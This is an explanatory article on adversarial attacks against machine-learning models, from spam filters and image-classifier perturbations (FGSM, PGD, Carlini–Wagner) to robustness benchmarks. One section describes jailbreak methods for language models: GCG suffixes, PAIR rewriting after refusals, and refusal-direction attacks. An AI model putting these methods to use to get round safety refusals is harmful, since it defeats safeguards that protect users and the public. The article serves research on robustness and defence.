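# Adversarial attacks on neural networks as a way to find their failures

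## What an adversarial attack is and what it can show

An adversarial attack is a search for inputs, training data or queries that make a machine-learning model fail. In the best-known kind, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the network mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The practice began with spam filters in 2004, spread to malware detectors and image classifiers, and now extends to chatbots and software agents that act on a user's behalf.

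*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing a model with adversarial attacks. First, someone may really attack it. Second, a designer may want to know the worst case even if no adversary exists, since a system that survives deliberate attack will probably survive bad luck too. Third, attacks reveal a difference between machines and people, because an attacker can often reduce a classifier to random guessing even on tasks where it is normally more accurate than humans.

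### Loss and gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function. An image goes in as a list of numbers, passes through layers of simple arithmetic, and comes out as a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights. If x is the input and w is the weights, the network computes f(x; w).

Training sets the weights, w, using examples whose correct labels, y, are known. The loss, L(f(x; w), y), is a number that is small when the network's scores favour y and large when they favour another label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many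 times.

An attacker can use the same calculus with the weights held fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel. If the entry for some pixel is 4, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04. The gradient shows which way to change every pixel to raise the loss, so small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large increase. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of this kind. Other attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

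### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training and calculate the share it gets right. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that this measures performance only if future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the test set. An attacker can violate both conditions by choosing inputs unlike anything in the test set and, after finding one mistake, sending the same input every time. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on the test set can therefore be wrong on every input the attacker sends.

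Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues take a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. An attack doesn't wait for the fault to turn up. It looks for it, and the quantity it tries to estimate is a worst-case loss:

average over test examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

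Here x′ is the altered input, D measures its distance from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An ordinary test needs only the outer average, which a few hundred or thousand samples estimate well. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many possible x′ to try. An attack approximates the maximum, and the approximation can be poor.

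### Threat models and distances

The formula has a definite meaning only once a threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one.

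Some attackers want any wrong answer, while others need a particular one. Goodfellow notes that someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building gains nothing from being mistaken for a stranger and has to pass for a person with access.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the weights and can compute gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attackers often build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Security engineers prefer to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, following the old cryptographic principle that designs leak and only small, replaceable secrets such as keys stay safe. A model that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand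 black-box attacks, but withstanding black-box attacks doesn't imply that it will withstand white-box ones.

For images, researchers usually state the budget with a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. If r is the list of changes to the pixels, the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change, max |rᵢ|. An L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, √(Σ rᵢ²). An L2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest change very little.

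The choice of distance measure matters. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A 4 was still a 4 after random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but the noise moved it 4.8 units in L2. The closest pair of different digits in the comparison, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart, so L2 put the noisy 4 further from its original than that 9 was from a 4. L∞ ordered the images sensibly, with a distance of 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 between different digits.

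Neither norm describes the limits on a real attacker. A malware author, for example, cares only that the altered program still runs. Goodfellow calls norm budgets a toy game for basic research. Carlini and colleagues defend their use because a model that fails against an attacker restricted in this way will almost certainly fail against one with more freedom. For language models, even a simplified problem of this kind is hard to construct. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's turn to such models, argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images, on which progress was already slow.

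### Inputs, training data and secrets

An attacker can interfere at different stages of a model's development and use. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sorts attacks by the intended damage: getting bad material past the model (integrity), disrupting the model for legitimate users (availability), or extracting confidential information (privacy).

Attacks on inputs change what a model receives without changing the model. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text-based filters could not detect it. Filter makers added software to extract the text, and spammers responded by adding random noise to the images.

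Data poisoning changes what a model learns by attacking its training data. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried this on a spam filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. The filter used a word's share of all the spam it had seen to estimate how strongly that word indicated spam. Graham-Cumming fed it junk messages, each containing one meaningless eight-letter word, so that the share of every genuine spam word shrank. After 341,700 junk messages, the filter's catch rate had dropped from 99.80 per cent to under 97 per cent. The method worked, but it got only 101 real spam messages delivered, and Graham-Cumming judged it impractical.

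Attacks on confidentiality use a model to reveal what its owner meant to keep private. Goodfellow cites the recovery of social security numbers from a trained language model. An attacker can also send a model many queries, train a copy on the replies, and use the copy to help build adversarial examples.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an official taxonomy along much the same lines, most recently set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, the section on generative AI adds prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads, as well as misuse and attacks on AI agents.

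### What success and failure prove

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack within the budget then makes it misclassify 300 of those. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still gets right under attack, is 60 per cent. Anyone can check the 300 failures by feeding the altered images to the network. The results for the other 600 are much less certain, because the attack may have missed a change that would cause an error. Adding a second attack can only lower this number or leave it unchanged. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how close it is depends on how good the search was.

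A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves only that this search did not find one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. They dismiss tests that run standard attacks on default settings, and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. One reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides or scrambles the gradient. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find the harmful inputs, but they still exist, and an attacker who searches another way could find them.

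A successful attack counts against a defence only if the attacker kept to the threat model the defence claimed to cover. It also does not show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

Researchers have two ways to make a failed attack more informative. One is to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label, which gives a lower bound on robustness. Certified defences offer such proofs, though as of 2022 they guaranteed less robustness than the best uncertified methods appeared to have. The other is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this by replacing the last layer of a defended network. It trains the new layer to distinguish random points well inside the permitted region around an image from others on the region's edge, so that every edge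 point is an adversarial example by construction. If the attack originally used to evaluate the defence can't find an adversarial example in the rebuilt network, its failure on the real network is weak evidence that the defence works. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test.

By itself, that result shows only that there were no good grounds for calling the eleven defences robust, not that they were broken. Stronger attacks later broke all eleven. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a complementary remedy, a public ranking called AttackBench that compares attack programs under one protocol so that testers can pick those that search well.

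A defence may be unbroken only because few people could afford to attack it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that defences for language models will get fewer outside checks than those for image classifiers did, because language models are expensive to run and the attacks on them were inefficient.

### From spam filters to the results of 2013

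An attack on a spam filter showed the difference between guessing and searching as early as 2004. At an MIT spam conference that year, Graham-Cumming reported adding random words to a spam message to try to make it look innocent. Only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. Graham-Cumming then sent 10,000 of them to one user, each with a hidden remote image that signalled when the message arrived, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. This produced a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

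*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter mathematically. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that make the filter accept it, giving up if that penalty exceeds the gain. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many added words an attacker would need. Using only public word lists, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 150 words or fewer. With test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough. The more accurate filter missed 31 per cent less spam in ordinary testing, but it also relied more on a few signs of legitimate mail, which an attacker might add.

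These filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and compared the total with a threshold. Many people hoped that more complicated models would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their harshest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on just 0.025 per cent of the files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear model. They used the gradient to work out which features to change.

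*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) attacked detectors that counted keywords in a PDF's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Attacks designed on a substitute detector trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Adding a term that drew each file towards known legitimate ones got the search moving again, and the attack then evaded the networks too, so its initial failure had not shown that they were robust.

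Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would turn one label into another. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. For an image x and a network f, they sought the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label, with every pixel still in its legal range. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed.

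The changes they found were almost invisible. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and the network labelled pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. Random noise did far less harm. Digits under noise so heavy that a person could barely read them were still labelled correctly about half the time, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

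This was surprising for two reasons. The networks did very well on new photographs, and most researchers assumed that a model which generalises to new pictures must also be stable under tiny changes to the pictures it knows. The same adversarial changes could also fool networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. Adversarial changes built for one network, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half 43 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3 per cent of the time. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples fill tiny, improbable pockets scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the networks'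 largely linear behaviour.

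## Experiments that compute an attack on a chosen model

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014. They reasoned that if a network behaves almost linearly around an ordinary image, an attacker can compute the best small change from a single gradient and skip the slow search that Szegedy's group used. Many later attacks on image classifiers either repeat the method's gradient step many times or find a substitute for the gradient.

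### The fast gradient sign method

In this white-box attack, the aim is to find the change r that raises the loss most without moving any pixel by more than ε. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

L(f(x + r; w), y) ≈ L(f(x; w), y) + Σ gᵢrᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can settle the pixels one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is rᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is rᵢ = −ε. The whole attack is then

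x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, since extra movement within an L∞ budget costs nothing. The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|.

The new method is faster than Szegedy's because it needs only one gradient per image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that the method was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest change to the image that would fool the network.

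Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered this much. A simple one-layer classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15 per cent. Their best-known picture uses a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and shows that ε = 0.007, about one brightness level out of 256, changed the answer of Google's GoogLeNet network. This was a single example, so it does not give an error rate.

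### Why random tests miss the failure

Choosing the sign of each input's change lets many small changes add up to a large one. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, where every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and each input can change by up to 0.01. The gradient of this score is the list of weights. If every input moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, each one adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

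If a coin toss decides the direction of each input's change instead, the changes are just as large, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

If the classifier changes its answer when the score falls by 0.5, the attacker can cause that fall with half the permitted change per input. For a random change to do the same, it would have to land almost 16 standard deviations from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. In a million random trials, the largest fall would typically be about 0.15, so a tester who ran them all would record no failures and might reasonably call the classifier stable.

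The gap between the worst-case shift and a typical random shift widens as inputs are added. In the general formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst-case shift is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. It grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows only with √n. If all the weights are the same size, the worst-case shift is √n times the typical random one. That is 32 times for 1,000 inputs, and more than 500 times for a 299-by-299-pixel colour picture, which has 268,203 inputs.

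Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far linearity explains their failures, but random noise and computed changes have different effects in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added to every pixel, as large as the attack's changes. It still misclassified 86.2 per cent of fast gradient sign examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise. Training on fast gradient sign examples instead reduced the error to 17.9 per cent.

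### Projected gradient descent

The straight-line approximation holds only near the starting image. By the end of a full step of size ε, the slope may have changed, and some pixels may have moved the wrong way. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore replaced the one long step with several short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this repeated attack under the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

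1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

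xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ; w), y)))

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where the projection stops it from going higher even if the gradient still points upwards. If the gradient changes sign on the way, later steps can lower the pixel's value again, which the single-step attack can't do.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but there may be a higher one elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues looked for higher maxima by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart from each other, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They accept that isolated higher maxima could exist, and the experiment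 can't rule them out because PGD could have missed them.

They then attacked two networks that had trained on PGD examples, a partial remedy known as adversarial training. The accuracies were:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 (pixels 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (pixels 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
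| PGD, long run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent under the single-step attack alone. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a tester who used only the single-step attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Networks trained only on single-step examples with a large perturbation budget learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

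Weak attacks have even led researchers to report impossible results. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, which used only the single-step attack and reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

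### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner instead sought a better solution to Szegedy's problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Their target was defensive distillation, which trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second on the first one's smoothed probabilities instead of the original labels. This defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

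Their L2 attack looks for the change r that minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · h(x + r)

The first term is the squared size of the change, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term measures how far the image is from being labelled t, the attacker's target:

h(x′) = max( [highest Zᵢ(x′) among labels other than t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the network's raw scores, or logits, which a final function called softmax converts to probabilities. With κ = 0, h is positive as long as another label scores higher than t, and zero once t has the highest score. After that, making the network more certain doesn't reduce h any further, so the attack can focus on shrinking the change. With a larger κ, the attack continues to raise t's score relative to the others until t leads by a margin, which produces high-confidence examples. High-confidence examples computed on an ordinary network also fooled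 a distilled one.

Much of the improvement came from the choice of h. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on 1,000 random cases with random targets. The version that used raw scores found an adversarial example every time. An otherwise similar version that compared probabilities found one in only 44 per cent of cases, because softmax makes a confident network's probabilities almost flat around the original image. For one such loss, the average gradient was about one-millionth at the original image and one-half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the attack moves quickly to the wrong label without keeping the change small.

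The attack also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by setting x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searching over v, which can take any value. Clipping out-of-range pixels at each step instead can disturb or stall the search. To choose c, the program runs 20 rounds of trial and adjustment with 10,000 gradient steps in each. This adds up to 200,000 steps for one image, compared with one step for the fast gradient sign method.

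The resulting changes were so small that rounding brightness levels to whole numbers, as image files require, could undo them. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded each result and, if the attack then failed, adjusted single pixels until it worked again. They also built versions for L∞ and for L0, which counts the pixels that change. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time ruling out changes to the pixels that matter least, until only a small set can still change.

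All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. In one extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the last bit of each pixel made the Inception v3 network give a wrong answer.

Neither PGD nor the Carlini–Wagner attack makes the other redundant. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with an add-on defence had a robust accuracy of 51.07 per cent under 100 steps of PGD and 52.22 per cent under a Carlini–Wagner attack, both at a budget of 8/255. The figure fell to 49.73 per cent when an image had to withstand all the attacks to count as correct, so some images that withstood one attack fell to another.

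### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can run any of these attacks on a substitute and rely on the resulting examples transferring to the target. Transfer depends on how alike the two models are. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. Examples computed from the network's own gradients cut its accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent. Examples from a separately trained copy, hardened in the same way, cut it to 64.2 per cent. Examples from a copy with only ordinary training left it at 86.0 per cent, so a tester using that substitute would have seen almost no weakness.

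Transferred examples can also show that a white-box test was too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their hardened MNIST network misclassified 17.9 per cent of fast gradient sign examples computed from its own gradient, but 19.6 per cent of those computed from an ordinary network. Both sets had the same perturbation budget, so the hardened network's true worst-case error was at least 19.6 per cent, and the white-box attack had underestimated it.

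### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can also query the target directly, sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks by what the target returns. Score-based attacks use the probabilities returned with each answer. Decision-based attacks use only the label and search for the boundary where it changes, which usually takes more queries.

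A common score-based method tracks the margin d(x), the probability of the leading label minus that of the runner-up. When the margin reaches zero, the label is about to change. The attacker draws m random directions u₁, …, uₘ, moves the image a tiny distance μ along each, and computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ [ (d(x + μuⱼ) − d(x)) / μ ] · uⱼ

Each term in the average is a direction multiplied by how fast the margin changes along it, so directions that barely change the margin contribute little. The average tends towards the true gradient. The attacker then takes a PGD step to reduce the margin and starts again.

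For the linear score with 1,000 inputs, an estimate from 100 random directions gets the sign of the gradient right for about 62 per cent of the inputs. That is enough for a step of 0.01 per input in the estimated directions to shift the score by about 0.25, eight times the typical shift from a random step. Changing one input at a time would recover every weight exactly with about 1,000 queries, but on a 299-by-299 colour picture this method would need more than 268,000 queries to get one gradient.

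Other attacks work without the estimate, by trying random changes to the image and keeping each one only if it reduces the margin. Square Attack, one of the more efficient programs of this kind, changes square patches.

Defenders often add random noise to a model's outputs. An attacker can average the noise away by repeating queries, so attacks take more queries but remain possible. Javeri and colleagues propose a wrapper that instead adjusts the returned probabilities systematically, so that the gradient the attacker estimates points in an unhelpful direction. The top label stays the same, so the model loses no accuracy. The wrapper substantially reduced the success rates of four recent attacks in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

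This defense deliberately masks gradients, so it protects against only some attacks. An attacker who uses only the labels still gets the same replies, and one who transfers an attack from another model may never need the probabilities.

### One change for many inputs

The attacks so far compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the model on most of the images to which an attacker adds it. Its objective is:

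the maximum, over all r with max |rᵢ| ≤ ε, of [ the average over images (x, y) of L(f(x + r), y) ]

In the worst-case loss for ordinary attacks, the maximum is inside the average, so each image gets the change that most increases its loss. Here the same change is applied to every image. For a given budget, it can do no more damage than individually computed changes, but the attacker has to compute it only once. To find it, the attacker can add up the gradients from a sample of images, take a PGD step, and repeat. The fair measure of success is the share of images not used in the search that the change causes the model to get wrong.

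Linear models have universal perturbations because the gradient points along the same weights for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this, without using the term, on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They took the signs of its weights as a single pattern, which they added to the images of one digit and subtracted from those of the other. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

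In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, so only experiments can show whether the same change works on many images. Researchers have tried several ways to find such changes, called universal perturbations. The *'adversarial examples' directory*, a bibliography kept by the writer Gwern, lists a 2017 paper by Hayes and Danezis on learning them with generative models, and a 2019 paper by Wallace and colleagues that extends the idea to text with "universal adversarial triggers" for language models.

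### Gradient search on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But while an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced with a different one. A small step along the gradient usually ends at numbers that correspond to no token. Switching to a real token changes the numbers by a large amount, and the gradient's straight-line approximation may be badly wrong over that distance. Trying every possible string is also infeasible, since there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens from a list of 50,000.

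In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which combines gradients with direct testing. The attacker adds a string of tokens to the end of a request that the model would normally refuse, then changes the string to lower a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of those swaps, measures the actual loss for each, keeps the best, and repeats. Because GCG checks each swap before accepting it, errors in the gradient slow the search but don't ruin it.

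The program looks for one string that works for many requests by adding up the loss over all of them, as in a search for a universal perturbation. Adding up the loss over several models favours strings that also work on other models. Zou and colleagues reported that strings computed on openly available models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they could not see.

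Later work improved the search. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of attack research, reports that Jia and colleagues reached nearly 100 per cent success by changing several tokens at a time and varying the target reply. Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed agreeing phrase with an objective based on the range of replies a model might give. This doubled the success rate on Meta's Llama 3 and raised it from 2 to 50 per cent on a defended model. Huang and colleagues targeted an internal direction associated with refusal, and succeeded 90 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 76 per cent on GPT-4o, two models whose weights OpenAI has not released.

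Talluri also describes PAIR, which doesn't need gradients. A second language model rewrites a request after each refusal, with success rates of 60 to 80 per cent after about 20 queries. These percentages come from different test sets and different judges of success, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The design of attack programs is also becoming automatic. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory* includes *Claudini*, a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues in which, according to its title, automated research discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms for language models.

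### Current scores on image benchmarks

For image classifiers, the main public record of these experiments is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defended models with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two improved forms of PGD, a third white-box attack that looks for small changes, and Square Attack. To enter, a model must have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust.

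The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces, demonstrates on 50 images why several attacks are better than one. A plain PGD attack puts a model's robust accuracy at 58 per cent. The first attack in AutoAttack lowers this to 54 per cent and the second to 52 per cent. The documentation gives these best results:

| Test | Ordinary accuracy of the best model | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of an undefended model |
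|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | not listed |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 0.00% |

The first row continues the CIFAR-10 test that Mądry's group used in 2017, when the figure was 45.8 per cent. By late 2020, the best listed model had reached 65.87 per cent. The figure therefore rose by about 20 points in the first three years, and it rose by about 8 in the next four. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no CIFAR-10 entry on the list later than 2024.

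The two accounts disagree about which model leads. Bunzel puts MeanSparse first with 75.28 per cent, while the documentation puts it second with 73.10 per cent. One possible reason is that RobustBench is meant to list the best known figure for each model, which an outside attack can lower, whereas Bunzel used AutoAttack scores.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top model in the documentation's list on 300 million synthetic images, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, and projected that it would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the projection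 extends to roughly a billion times more computation than they tested.

In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy under this attack would also be about 90 per cent. The L∞ budget is meant to keep the original label valid, but on images this small, the attack changed the picture so much in roughly one case in ten that the label no longer fitted. Part of the gap between 74 and 100 per cent therefore comes from images that no longer match their labels.

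Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images than undefended models do. Bunzel calculated that the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ ranking had an average accuracy of 87.49 per cent on these images, about 7.6 points lower than undefended networks with the same or a similar design. More than half of the comparisons across all the rankings had to use a similar design, but the CIFAR-10 gap was nearly the same, 7.9 points, when only exact matches were included.

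A high robustness score applies only to the kind of change tested. The documentation on the Ecosyste.ms page reports that, on pictures with heavy artificial fog, an undefended CIFAR-10 network got 74.4 per cent right, while three robust ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training still helps on average across other kinds of image damage. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that ran nine types of attack at twenty strengths against sixteen models. When the attacker could pick the worst combination for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

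Attack programs are still improving. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces GRS, an attack that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Like GCG, it uses the gradient to propose changes and the measured loss to choose which to keep. The paper compares GRS with sAA, an existing suite for the same problem, in 18 main settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger in eight and level in nine. On CIFAR-10, GRS broke 455 test cases that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed, so testing with either program alone would have overstated the models' robustness.

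## Theory and experiments on why small changes fool a network

An attack program can find a harmful change without revealing why the network is so sensitive to it. Researchers have proposed many causes, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that there is still no consensus. The cause matters for defence because, if adversarial examples result from accidents of training, a better training method might remove them without reducing accuracy. If they exploit information that networks use to classify ordinary images, removing them may make the networks less accurate.

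### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to networks' near-linear behaviour, which lets many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. They point out that designers choose this behaviour because it makes networks easier to train. For example, a popular component called a ReLU returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so it is linear on either side of zero. Consistent with this explanation, linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and a single gradient step is often enough to fool a deep network.

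Near-linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, but other results show that it can't be the whole explanation. PGD's repeated steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry's hardened CIFAR-10 network about ten points further than a single step did. If the network were linear within the perturbation budget, one full-size step would have been the best possible attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

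### Geometry in many dimensions

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. For some mathematically defined kinds of data, theorists have proved that any boundary between classes passes close to a large share of the points, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections. People also recognise most of the altered pictures, so robust recognition of photographs must be possible to a large extent.

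Salvatore and colleagues look for the problem in the network's own geometry. For each class, they consider the region of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy:

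d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

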